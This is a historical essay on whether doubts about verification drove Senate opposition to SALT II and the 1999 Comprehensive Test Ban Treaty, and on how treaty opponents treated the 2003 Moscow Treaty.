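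Critics feared that the heavy missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. Brown agreed that the silos would become vulnerable between 1982 and 1986, but argued that this would happen with or without SALT II. He thought the treaty's limits would at least make the period more predictable. Both sides accepted that the United States could count the missiles, but they disagreed over whether a ceiling of 308 was safe, which better radar could not resolve.

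Garn made the same complaints at length in a speech at Hillsdale College, which the college printed in September 1979. He was a Republican who flew with a refuelling squadron in the Air Force reserve, which gave him some authority when he argued that the Backfire could reach American targets. In *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, he recalled that Carter had first asked Moscow to cut the SS-18s to 150, but the Soviets had asked for 308 and got it. He also objected to a 600-kilometre limit on the range of cruise missiles launched from land or sea. Missiles fired from submarines at that range could reach half the American population, he said, but only 2 to 5 per cent of the Soviet Union. The limit was part of a protocol due to expire at the end of 1981, although critics feared it would set a precedent.

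Garn turned to verification only after all this, though he called it more critical than the missiles or the bomber. He wanted on-site inspection but did not expect to get it. He said the administration was lying about replacements for the Iranian posts, and that the earliest possible date for them was 1984. He also argued that a U-2 could not carry a large enough antenna and would have to be in the air at the right moment. But he promised to help the administration rebuild the lost capability.

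Garn's list of alleged Soviet violations of the first SALT agreement was weaker than his technical argument. According to the Heritage Foundation, which was itself suspicious of Moscow, the United States had raised the main cases with the Soviets:

- **New silos.** The Soviets had built about 150 of them. They said the silos were for launch control, and Washington accepted this in 1977. Heritage thought it implausible that Moscow would install that many illegal missiles knowing that the United States would notice.
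- **Old launchers.** The Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 launchers, and agreed to hold back new submarines until they had finished.
- **The SS-19 missile.** At about 100 cubic metres, it was much bigger than the 70 cubic metres that Washington had announced as the limit for light missiles. But Moscow had never agreed to that figure.

The SS-19 still gave senators a reason to worry. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Moscow had unexpectedly managed to fit it into slightly enlarged silos, getting round a safeguard the United States thought it had obtained. Garn's charge of secrecy was also partly true, because the committee found that officials who needed information about possible violations had for a time not received it. The Standing Consultative Commission met in private and could not publish its proceedings without both countries' consent.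 Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, conceded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that this conflicted with the American preference for openness, though he thought privacy had helped the commission solve problems.

Garn said that he believed in limiting strategic arms and would welcome deep, fair cuts. He also said, before he discussed verification, that SALT II had enough flaws to justify defeating it. He therefore had several objections, each sufficient for him to oppose the treaty, and working monitoring posts in Iran would have removed only the one about verification.

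Kupperman, more bluntly, called SALT II bad on strategic and political grounds, and wrote that a bad agreement would still be bad if it were "wholly verifiable". He then listed the ways in which SALT II could not be verified. The verification complaint was an extra argument that could appeal to people who did not share his views on nuclear strategy. It would be unfair to call it a disguise, since he stated his other objections openly. Bennett thought that opponents were exploiting a technical issue to frighten the public.

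According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, he and Carter agreed that the American nuclear deterrent had serious problems but disagreed about how SALT II would affect political support for new weapons. Carter's team believed the treaty would help persuade Congress to pay for them. Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreement, opposed the treaty because he expected a modest agreement to weaken that support and so lead to worse bargains later. If he was right, this would have happened even with a perfectly monitored treaty.

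The Senate Armed Services Committee's report also covered more than monitoring. It said SALT II needed "major changes" to serve American security. That passage is quoted in *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, an article by opponents of the treaty published in The Christian Science Monitor in late 1980. The article itself attacked the treaty over inequality, the Backfire bomber, cruise missiles and Carter's weakness as a negotiator. It mentioned verification once, when describing the kind of agreement that should come next.

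### Defence spending and party politics

Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, was open to supporting the treaty, but in July 1979 he made his support conditional on defence spending growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had promised NATO 3 per cent, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said inflation had reduced the actual increases to well below that. Alexander Haig, who had just retired as NATO's commander, agreed with Nunn and urged the Senate to put off ratification.

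By December the administration seemed to be making progress. Nunn and 18 other senators from both parties wrote to Carter about the treaty. In his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979), he thanked them for commending his five-year defence programme and noted their comments on some of the treaty's terms, the shift in military strength towards the Soviet Union, and Soviet-American relations. He did not mention verification. Some of the 19 may have raised it in their comments on the terms, since one of them, John Warner of Virginia, had asked in July for Soviet recognition of American listening posts in other countries. But if verification had been the group's main obstacle, Carter would have had good reason to address it.

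Byrd reached his decision in a similar way, although in May he had expected verification to help decide the vote. According to Guidry, when Byrd endorsed the treaty in October, he said that Carter's written assurances about new cruise missiles and the MX, a planned American land-based missile, had resolved his last concerns. He was still somewhat interested in monitoring, and proposed an amendment that would have required the president to disclose verification reports to the Senate (Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*).

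This kind of bargaining is common in arms control. Research on the *ratification premium* assumes that presidents with a reputation as doves lack credibility when they argue for arms reductions, and examines what they must offer to win those reductions anyway. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber and planned to withdraw troops from South Korea. A senator who doubted his toughness could ask for new weapons as reassurance that satellite monitoring could not provide.

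The motives of Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican leader, are harder to judge. Platt thought Baker might have brought eight to ten moderate Republicans with him. In the spring of 1979 Baker offered to be an "honest broker" between the White House and sceptical senators who might accept an improved treaty, but the administration declined. Carter had also campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978, although Baker had just taken a political risk by supporting the president's Panama Canal treaties. Platt conceded that Baker, who wanted to be president, might have voted no regardless.

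By the end of 1979 Baker was running for president against the treaty. Richard Lugar of Indiana managed his campaign and cast his proxy votes in the Foreign Relations Committee. FAS reported that Lugar would not promise to support SALT II even if the committee accepted an amendment he had offered. He said that the treaty had many problems and that even its opponents had a duty to try to fix them. That position was reasonable, but it meant that accepting his amendment would not have secured his vote. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, whose aide said he had 50 amendments ready, already thought the treaty "dead in the water".

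Dan Caldwell's study of the ratification debate, *The dynamics of domestic politics and arms control*, also emphasised politics, concluding that Carter should have finished SALT II quickly and presented it as Nixon's treaty. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said in 1981 that the Senate would probably have approved it if the negotiators had finished 8 to 12 months earlier. But his judgement doesn't show which explanation is right, because in the second half of 1978 the Iranian posts were still open, relations with Moscow were less hostile and the presidential campaign was further off.

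### Soviet conduct in Africa and Cuba

Linkage means making approval of an arms treaty depend on the other side's conduct elsewhere. Garn began his Hillsdale speech with it, before he discussed missiles or monitoring. He complained that the administration wanted the Senate to ignore Soviet actions in Africa and Southeast Asia and the Soviet use of Cuban forces. He said it made no sense to consider SALT II "in a vacuum", and promised to bring all of these issues into the Senate debate.

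Brzezinski also blamed events in Africa, saying that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", the region where Soviet and Cuban support had helped Ethiopia defeat Somalia in 1978. In the late summer of 1979 the discovery of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused another dispute. Carter called the brigade unacceptable and later accepted it, which opponents took as proof that he would not stand up to Moscow.

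The brigade probably hardened opinion but didn't cause most of the opposition. In polls by NBC News and the Associated Press, support for the treaty fell from 72 per cent in April 1979 to 50 per cent in July and 43 per cent in September. About three quarters of the drop came before the brigade made news.

Critics had a reasonable argument that linkage and verification belonged together. If Soviet behaviour abroad suggested that Moscow would break its word, senators had more need of proof that it was keeping the treaty. A senator could therefore consistently raise both Soviet conduct in Africa and missile telemetry. A few months before his speech, Garn and four other senators met Leonid Brezhnev, who told them that the Warsaw Pact had received no additional men, tanks or aircraft in ten years. Garn considered this an obvious lie. The Heritage Foundation similarly argued that alleged violations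 mattered most for what they showed about Soviet attitudes.

A senator who cares about Soviet conduct in Africa because it is evidence of dishonesty should care about it less as monitoring improves. The chance of undetected cheating is the chance that Moscow tries to cheat multiplied by the chance that the United States fails to detect it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Soviet conduct in Africa raises a senator's estimate of the first chance from 20 to 60 per cent. If the United States has a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the chance of undetected cheating rises from 10 to 30 per cent. If it has a 95 per cent chance, the increase is only from 1 to 3 per cent.

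Garn argued instead that SALT II would give the Soviet Union nuclear superiority and that Moscow would use it for military adventures, of which Africa was an early example. On this view, the danger would be the same even if the Soviet Union kept every term of the treaty. Toon also distrusted Moscow but supported the treaty, because he believed that the United States could catch any violation that mattered and that rejecting the treaty would make the rivalry less stable.

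### The 1982 dispute over observing the treaty

Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II in 1980, calling it "fatally flawed" because it allowed a Soviet build-up. In May 1982, as president, he said that the United States would do nothing to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The Foreign Relations Committee then passed a joint resolution supporting that policy.

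*4 Senators Challenge President on SALT II* (St. John, 1982) describes a letter of protest that four Republican senators, Helms, John East, Robert Kasten and Steven Symms, sent to Reagan on 27 June. They said that the Soviets were not showing restraint, and implied that Reagan's support for the resolution amounted to surrender to nuclear blackmail. They also objected that a joint resolution needed only a simple majority in each house, so it would put SALT II into effect without the two-thirds vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty. They added that Moscow would enjoy all the benefits of American compliance, though it had said publicly that it would not observe the terms itself.

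Party loyalty can't explain this letter, because the senators were opposing a popular president of their own party who agreed with them on most other matters. Its main arguments concerned the treaty's legal status and Soviet military power. The constitutional argument would have applied even if Soviet compliance could have been fully verified.

Other opponents of the resolution were ready to cite Soviet violations. Ray McCrory, an arms control specialist whom the CIA had recently dismissed, believed that the Soviets had put 180 to 200 SS-16s into operation at their Plesetsk test range. The CIA's own count was reportedly 80 to 90. SALT II prohibited any deployment of this mobile missile, so even the lower figure would have been a violation. The twofold gap between the estimates supported critics who said that mobile missiles were hard to count, but the charge also relied on American monitoring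 having detected the missiles. Once critics were accusing Moscow of specific violations, they disagreed with the administration less about detection than about what the United States should do next.

Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he accused the Soviets of deploying a second new type of intercontinental missile, exceeding the limit on launchers and bombers, and encrypting the telemetry from their missile tests. Glenn had tried to restrict such encryption in 1979.

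## Did doubts about verification defeat the test ban treaty in 1999?

Doubts about verification helped defeat the test ban treaty, but they probably did not decide the vote. Most leading opponents cared more about whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing, and better monitoring of other countries could not have settled that. The opposition's leaders also arranged the vote so that senators had neither the time nor the right to negotiate better safeguards against cheating. But Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had helped steer several arms treaties through the Senate, did raise detailed and apparently sincere objections to how this one would catch violators.

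### How the treaty came to a vote

The political scientist Terry Deibel reconstructed the defeat in "The Death of a Treaty" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2002), quoting aides from both parties. Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) to the Senate in September 1997. For two years Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold a hearing on it.

Helms delayed the test ban for reasons unrelated to verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, he wrote to Clinton in January 1998 that it would have to wait until the Senate had received the Kyoto Protocol on global warming and changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that restricted missile defences. In the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), Helms said he was unwilling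 to leave Americans "naked against a very possible missile attack". He also listed 14 hearings at which his committee had discussed the test ban. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that none of them had been about the treaty itself.

In the spring of 1999 Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and a few colleagues began asking other Republicans how they would vote on the treaty, avoiding anyone who might make the effort public. Their staff wrote briefing books, and they arranged for former defence secretaries and weapons scientists to speak to senators who were leaning against the treaty. By the end of September 42 of the 55 Republican senators had pledged to vote no, eight more than Kyl needed to defeat it.

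The Democrats knew nothing of this. Polls showed that 70 to 80 per cent of the public favoured the treaty, and in July all 45 Democratic senators had publicly asked Helms for hearings. When he refused, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to stand on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business.

On 30 September the Republican leader, Trent Lott of Mississippi, suddenly offered a vote within a week. The Democrats held out for more debating time and accepted the next day. Some thought they would look foolish if they turned down a vote they had been demanding for months. Others hoped that Republicans would back down rather than defeat a popular treaty in public. White House officials told the Senate Democrats to refuse the offer, but the president's advisers were divided too. Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society, reported that one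 group saw a vote as "win-win", because a defeat would give the Democrats an issue for the 2000 election.

Under the terms in the Congressional Record (1999) for 1 October, senators would debate the treaty for 14 hours, and each party's leader could propose one relevant amendment. No other amendments, conditions or reservations were allowed. Two years earlier, Clinton's officials had won approval for the Chemical Weapons Convention by negotiating almost two dozen conditions with doubtful senators. Deibel thought the limit assured Helms that nobody could make the test ban acceptable to Republicans in the same way.

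Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, called the procedure unfair even as he agreed to it. On the day of the vote, Lott said that the chemical weapons treaty was the only recent one to have received as much time on the Senate floor. Daschle disputed this, saying that the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor, and that the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) had received 19 days of hearings and five on the floor.

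On 5 October senators from both parties told Clinton over dinner that he was going to lose. His administration then spent a week promoting the treaty while trying to call off the vote. On 11 October he asked both leaders for a postponement, conceding that many senators had "honest disagreements" with the treaty, according to International Information Programs' *Clinton Asks Senate to Postpone the Vote on CTBT October 12*, a government report. Lott's second condition was that Clinton promise not to seek a vote for the rest of his presidency, which Clinton refused to do.

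Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay. But changing the agreement required unanimous consent, so any senator could block the change. When Lott and Daschle seemed close to a deal, Helms, Kyl and three other Republicans reportedly hurried to Lott's office to say they would block it. One of the three, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, had said the day before that there was "no conservative victory" in a postponement, because it would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty.

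The Senate could still have avoided the vote. It had broken off the treaty debate to deal with a farm spending bill, and could return to it only if a majority agreed. On 13 October Lott moved to return to the treaty, and the Congressional Record shows that the motion passed by 55 to 45, with all the Republicans in favour and all the Democrats against. The Republicans in favour included the 24 who had asked for a delay, which the motion ruled out, and the four who then voted for the treaty. John Warner of Virginia, who had helped to organise the letter, explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader.

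### Warheads that nobody could test

Opponents worried most about what a permanent ban would do to American weapons. Kyl set out this argument in his speech opening the debate on 8 October, printed in the Congressional Record.

A nuclear warhead typically has thousands of parts. Its plutonium, uranium and tritium decay, which alters the materials around them. Designers expected a warhead to last about 20 years, and for decades the United States replaced old designs with new ones that it had tested. It stopped testing in 1992. Under the treaty, engineers would have to keep the old designs working indefinitely by replacing worn parts, eventually including the plutonium cores, or "pits". They could never set off a rebuilt warhead to check it. Some of the original chemicals had become illegal, and some of the documentation was incomplete.

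Kyl quoted a 1993 report in which the first President Bush told Congress that about a third of the warhead designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems found after deployment. He also argued that a ban would leave warheads less safe than they could be. Only one of the nine types in the arsenal had all six available safety features, and one had none.

The Clinton administration's answer was the Stockpile Stewardship Program. For about $4.5 billion a year, the weapons laboratories would study ageing warheads with supercomputer simulations, laser experiments and tests of components that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The Energy Department aimed to have all the tools in place by 2010. Kyl supported the programme but did not believe it could replace nuclear testing.

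Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition campaigning for the treaty, replied in the Arms Control Association's journal that technicians find most faults by taking sample warheads apart. According to a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories, nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. He also wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had considered 15 more tests to make some warheads safer, but that the Defense Department had rejected the upgrades as a poor investment.

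Kimball's figure is only a partial answer to the complaint. It shows how people found defects, while Bush's figure concerned designs that needed a test to resolve a problem, however it was found. Technicians might find a fault on the workbench and still be unsure that their repair would work. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons since 1950, addressed this doubt more directly. He told senators that parts rebuilt to their original specifications would be as good as they were when first made.

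The directors of the three laboratories testified on 7 October. They had endorsed the stewardship programme in February 1998 but now sounded less certain. Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore called it "an excellent bet", though not a sure thing, and John Browne of Los Alamos called it a work in progress. Treaty opponents quoted them in the debate that followed. The day after the hearing, the directors wrote that they were confident the programme could maintain the deterrent if Congress kept funding it, and that the president could withdraw from the treaty if they were wrong.

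Deibel could not tell why the directors had changed their tone. They might have learned something new, been unwilling as scientists to call anything certain, or seen that the treaty would fail and wanted to be on the winning side. Kimball suspected that the laboratories stressed the programme's difficulties partly to protect their budgets.

Monitoring has no bearing on this dispute. The treaty would have barred American engineers from testing a repaired warhead even if Washington could have detected every foreign test, however small.

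### What the opponents put first

Besides reliability, Deibel lists two basic Republican arguments against the treaty, that it would not stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons and that its monitoring system would fail to catch cheats. The order in which opponents made these arguments and the space they gave each are a rough guide to what mattered to them.

James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and four other former defence secretaries wrote to the Senate's leaders on 6 October. In their letter, carried in the Washington Times' *Former Defense Chiefs Oppose Pact* (1999), they told senators to focus on "one dominant, inescapable result", declining confidence in the American stockpile.

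| Opponent | Order of arguments | Space given to verification |
|---|---|---|
| Six former defence secretaries, 6 October | Reliability, proliferation, verification | One paragraph of eleven, against eight for reliability |
| Richard Lugar, 7 October | Reliability, verification, enforcement | About a fifth, with nearly as much again on enforcement |
| Jon Kyl, 8 October | Reliability and safety, proliferation, verification | Just under a quarter, against nearly two fifths for reliability and safety |
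| Bob Smith, 12 October | Verification, proliferation, reliability | A short passage, as he left the subject mainly to others |

Smith is the only one of the four who began with verification. But he called the risk to the arsenal "perhaps most important" in his speech (Congressional Record, 12 October) and treated the stewardship programme as the central issue. Mackubin Owens, a Naval War College professor who welcomed the treaty's defeat, gave four reasons for it in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* (1999) and put verification and enforcement last.

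Lott and Warner had shown the same priorities when they scheduled the vote. Lott told the Senate that safety and reliability went "right to the heart of the whole issue", and that senators needed to settle them before discussing what the treaty would mean for Pakistan, India or North Korea. Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, planned hearings mostly about the stockpile. Neither man mentioned verification in that exchange, though Daschle predicted that someone soon would.

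Order and length are imperfect evidence of which objections mattered most. Former defence secretaries might write mostly about weapons because they know more about them than about seismology, and a speaker may save a strong argument for the end. Kyl presented verification as a serious objection, calling the treaty "totally unverifiable". Other opponents gave it more weight in retrospect. The Heritage Foundation's *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, which criticised a later report in favour of the treaty, named the fear that the treaty was "unverifiable and unenforceable" first among the Senate's concerns.

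Kyl's argument about proliferation also made it less important to verify compliance by some countries. He said North Korea, Iran and Iraq could build simple bombs without testing them, as the United States had done with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. George Tenet, the CIA director, had told the Senate much the same in 1997. If they were right, even a network that detected every test would give little warning of a new nuclear power. Kyl's complaint about undetected testing mattered mainly for countries that already had advanced weapons, above all Russia and China.

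### Tests too small to detect

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but no sensor can detect them at every size. Kyl said that the United States could not confidently detect and identify a test of one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) or less. Lugar put the threshold higher, at "a few kilotons".

The treaty's own monitoring network, still under construction in 1999, was supposed to detect explosions above one kiloton, but only if the tester made no effort to hide them. Without concealment, that threshold seems good enough, since Kyl acknowledged that American designers had generally needed tests of between one and ten kilotons to prove a new weapon.

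A tester could hide an explosion by decoupling, which means muffling it in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban had promoted this technique in 1959 and 1960. According to Kyl, it can shrink the seismic signal by as much as a factor of 70. A one-kiloton test would then produce the signal of an unmuffled explosion of about 14 tons, and a ten-kiloton test that of about 140 tons. A decoupled explosion would have to reach 70 kilotons to match an unmuffled one-kiloton blast, assuming the full factor applies to large explosions, which need very large cavities.

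William Cohen, Clinton's defence secretary, supported the treaty but admitted that the United States would not detect every test that a country tried to hide. The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America, in Deibel's paraphrase, said that the monitoring network would make secret testing impossible. That claim was too strong, because the treaty banned even the smallest explosions, which the network could not be sure of detecting. The American intelligence agencies had last assessed their ability to monitor the treaty in 1997. They had decided that they needed a new estimate because of new information, but it was not due until after the Senate voted.

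Very small tests also raised a legal disagreement that better sensors could not have resolved. A hydronuclear test sets off a chain reaction that may release less energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive. In a subcritical experiment, the nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and John Holum, a senior State Department official, had told the Senate that American negotiators chose not to seek a definition. According to Lugar, Russia thought the treaty allowed both kinds of experiment, the United States thought it allowed only subcritical ones, and some other countries thought it allowed neither.

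How much an undetected test would matter depends on what the tester could learn from it.

| Size of test | What a country could learn | Could others detect it in 1999? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear | Kyl said it could improve understanding of weapons physics, check old weapons and train staff. JASON, a group of scientists advising the government, saw little use in it for developing a new type of weapon | Almost certainly not |
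| Up to a few hundred tons | Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, said it could help with certain designs. Kimball said it was too small to assess a two-stage thermonuclear weapon | Not with confidence |
| One to ten kilotons | Generally enough to prove a new design | Yes, unless the tester muffled it |

Kimball's case resembled Harold Brown's "double bind" argument for SALT II, that cheating too small to notice would be too small to matter. Kyl used much the same standard as Brown, asking for confidence that the United States would detect militarily significant cheating in time. But he counted a test as significant if it gave a country any information that helped it maintain or improve its weapons. By that definition even a tiny test could be significant, so the treaty was bound to fail his standard.

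Robinson linked verification with reliability. He warned that the United States would face "an intolerable disadvantage" if it gave up all testing while other countries tested up to the limit of detection. Smith made a similar argument on the Senate floor, saying that the United States would gradually lose its lead if its warheads deteriorated while other countries secretly tested theirs. An opponent who reasoned this way could be sincere about verification, and better monitoring would have reduced the danger. But the former secretaries expected the American stockpile to decline even if every other country obeyed the treaty, and better monitoring would not have prevented that.

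Robinson thought sensors were very unlikely ever to identify the smallest tests. James Woolsey, Clinton's first CIA director, thought a ban on all yields was close to impossible to verify from a distance. In their view, better technology could detect smaller tests but never all of them, so the only complete remedy was to allow small tests.

### The changes that might have won votes

Deibel names three provisions that Republicans who favoured international cooperation would have welcomed:

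- an escape clause allowing countries to leave after ten years
- permission for some limited nuclear testing
- less demanding procedures for requesting a challenge inspection.

American negotiators had given them up under fierce opposition from other countries.

Only the change to inspections would have made cheating easier to catch. The escape clause would have limited the risk of relying on stewardship. Allowing small tests would have given engineers some way to check their repairs, and it would have moved the limit closer to what sensors could detect. It could therefore have appealed to senators worried about reliability and to those worried about verification, so support for it would not have shown which worry was stronger.

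The Senate could not have obtained these changes quickly, because 154 countries had already signed the treaty. In the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, a press conference held the day after the vote, the former arms negotiator Thomas Graham said that other countries would not even discuss allowing small tests. He thought the ten-year clause might be negotiable, but that countries without nuclear weapons would demand in return that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they had promised not to acquire any, also last only ten years.

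But senators could have attached conditions to American ratification, as they had with the chemical weapons treaty. Clinton had already promised six safeguards, including a commitment to withdraw if the stockpile ever needed testing. With more time, doubters could have asked for further commitments on monitoring, such as more spending on American sensors or regular reports on what those sensors could detect, but the agreement of 1 October prevented that. Kyl's group had pressed for a quick rejection and had not offered to support the treaty in return for better verification.

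Spurgeon Keeny, who also spoke at the press conference, believed that the firmest opponents would have rejected even a ten-year treaty that permitted small tests, because it would still have endorsed limits on testing. He had noticed that many people in the debate wanted tests to develop new weapons. Keeny was a committed supporter of the ban, so his view of its opponents calls for some caution. But the six former secretaries urged the Senate to preserve the country's right to test, which even a perfectly verifiable ban would have taken away.

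*Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, from International Information Programs, reports that after the vote, many Republicans who had opposed the treaty said the United States should continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. Senators who preferred the moratorium were probably more worried about a permanent commitment than about undetected cheating. The United States did not test under the moratorium either, so Russia and China would gain as much from secret tests as they would under the treaty, and Washington had no right to request an inspection. But the United States could end the moratorium whenever it liked.

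### Lugar, Specter and the senators who wanted to wait

Lugar gave the most careful version of the verification objection. He had fought for Senate approval of the intermediate-range missile treaty, both START treaties, limits on conventional forces in Europe and the Chemical Weapons Convention. When he announced on 7 October that he opposed the test ban treaty, its slim chances of approval fell further.

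In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999), Lugar compared the test ban's inspections with those for chemical weapons. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless the governing council votes to stop it. Under the test ban, the United States would have to persuade 29 other countries to vote for one. The inspected country could also put up to 50 square kilometres off limits. Lugar compared this to the quarrels over Iraq's presidential palaces, where United Nations inspectors had been looking for banned weapons.

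He also doubted that anyone would punish a country caught testing. The treaty relied mainly on sanctions, and the United States was struggling to keep other countries behind its sanctions on Iraq. At the United Nations, any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a response. Fred Iklé had raised the same concern in 1961, and better sensors would not resolve it.

Lugar's complaint about inspections passes the remedy test better than anything Kyl said. It was specific, and an existing treaty that Lugar had supported contained the solution. Other Republicans also wanted easier inspections. But Lugar began with the stockpile, calling the stewardship programme unproven and far from ready. He suggested that the most important debate might be over whether to resume limited testing. Easier inspections would have removed one of his objections, but not those about the stockpile and enforcement.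 His doubts about the stockpile might have faded, since he accepted that the programme could meet the country's needs in the future.

Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, judged the same evidence differently. In a floor speech on 8 October, printed in the Congressional Record, he called both the verification system and the stewardship programme "reasonably effective". He acknowledged that monitoring would miss some low-yield tests. But the United States had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons, and he thought a small risk of cheating was better than an arms race between India and Pakistan, which had both tested in 1998. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told him that the country was in good shape on both verification and the stockpile. Specter had defended Reagan's missile defence programme against critics who thought it would breach the ABM Treaty, so he was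 not a reflexive supporter of arms control.

Specter also reported a conversation with Warner, who had told Republicans after five hours of secret briefings that the record was adequate to justify voting against the treaty. When Specter pressed him, Warner agreed that it was also adequate to justify voting for it, depending on how one looked at the evidence. Two Republicans with the same classified information thus disagreed about how much risk to accept, much as senators on the Intelligence Committee had over SALT II.

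Deibel thought that some of the 24 Republicans who signed the letter asking for delay opposed the treaty but wanted to spare the United States the embarrassment of rejecting it outright. Others were undecided because they had heard little testimony and had no report from the Foreign Relations Committee. Chuck Hagel of Nebraska complained that the Senate was "trapped in a political swamp". Lugar said that many senators knew little about the treaty, and that even specialists like him had not given it much attention.

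Undecided senators were the most likely to be conditional opponents. No one can tell how many of them would have supported the treaty if they had received better answers about monitoring, because every Republican voted with Lott to return to the treaty. The vote shows that they cared more that day about party unity than about delaying the treaty.

### Politics or substance

Lott insisted after the vote that it had been only about the substance of the treaty. Clinton called it "partisan politics of the worst kind" (*The President's News Conference*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). Owens agreed with Lott, noting that Lugar and other Republicans who could hardly be called extremists or isolationists had voted no. John Isaacs, a veteran arms control lobbyist, thought the final two weeks had been at least "three parts politics" to one part substance.

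There is plenty of evidence that party politics played a part. The Senate had tried Clinton earlier in 1999 after his impeachment, and many Republicans loathed him. Lott had told Democrats that he would never again risk the kind of conservative anger that followed his vote for the chemical weapons treaty. A Republican aide told Deibel that the party's activists wanted a public victory over something of Clinton's. Some Democrats expected to use a defeat against Republicans in 2000, and Al Gore's first television advertisement of the presidential campaign attacked the vote.

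Party politics explains the timing and the Republicans' near-unanimity better than it explains their arguments. Warner, Lugar and Pete Domenici of New Mexico had all voted for the chemical weapons treaty while Clinton was president, so dislike of him cannot be the whole reason they rejected the test ban. Two days before the vote, Clinton acknowledged that many of the disagreements were honest.

Deibel concluded that Lott and Clinton were each partly right. He also argued that the treaty's design made honest doubts harder to overcome. Senators had to be nearly certain about the stewardship programme, the monitoring system and the future of nuclear deterrence to accept a permanent ban on every test, and all of these were uncertain. A ten-year treaty would have required less confidence, because the Senate could have reconsidered it after a decade of experience. On this account, the permanent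 commitment made doubts about verification more important, and the rushed debate left senators no time to resolve them.

Graham thought that several months of hearings might have given the treaty a chance. Isaacs agreed that a longer public campaign might have changed minds, unless Republicans were determined to oppose the treaty however long the debate lasted. Helms and Kyl seem to have been that determined. In the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999), Biden said that the fight was really about whether arms control would survive, and that Helms had been honest in treating it as about more than one treaty. Kyl's group had secured enough pledges to defeat the test ban before the Armed Services Committee opened its hearings.

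## Did the same senators demand verification in treaties they supported?

Often they did not. In March 2003 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to approve a nuclear arms treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions of its own. Of the 51 senators who had voted against the test ban in 1999, 35 took part, and all of them voted yes. The difference is partly innocent, because the new treaty required so little of the United States that Russian cheating would have done little harm. But that would mean these senators cared first about what a treaty required of their own country, and about verification only when the requirements were serious.

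### The Moscow Treaty

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002. Each country promised to cut its deployed strategic warheads from about 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2005), the treaty left out the detailed definitions, counting rules, elimination procedures and monitoring provisions that had become common in arms agreements. It was three pages long, compared with about 300 pages for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut strategic weapons.

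Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, supported the treaty but listed its gaps in the Congressional Record for 5 March 2003. Neither country had to destroy a single warhead, missile or submarine. Russia had not said what it counted as a strategic warhead. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. The limit applied only on the last day of 2012, the day the treaty expired.

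That timing made it impossible to apply the usual American standard of detecting serious cheating in time to respond. A country could not violate the limit until the day it lapsed, so even perfect monitoring would have left no time to respond before the treaty expired.

Biden recalled conservative senators refusing to support earlier treaties unless they were certain the other side had destroyed its weapons. They used to warn, he said, that the Soviets would take their missiles and "hide them in barns". Now Russia could legally store its surplus warheads in a barn, and no conservative was objecting.

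### What opponents of the test ban said in 2003

Richard Lugar, who had become chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty's verification "sufficient" because START I's inspections would continue until 2009 and American teams were already in Russia helping to dismantle weapons. The teams worked under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which he had founded with Sam Nunn in 1991. At one site, American equipment was taking apart four intercontinental missiles a month. Lugar also thought that strict verification had been a legitimate demand during the Cold War, when Soviet cheating could have threatened America's survival, but that treaties should now suit new conditions.

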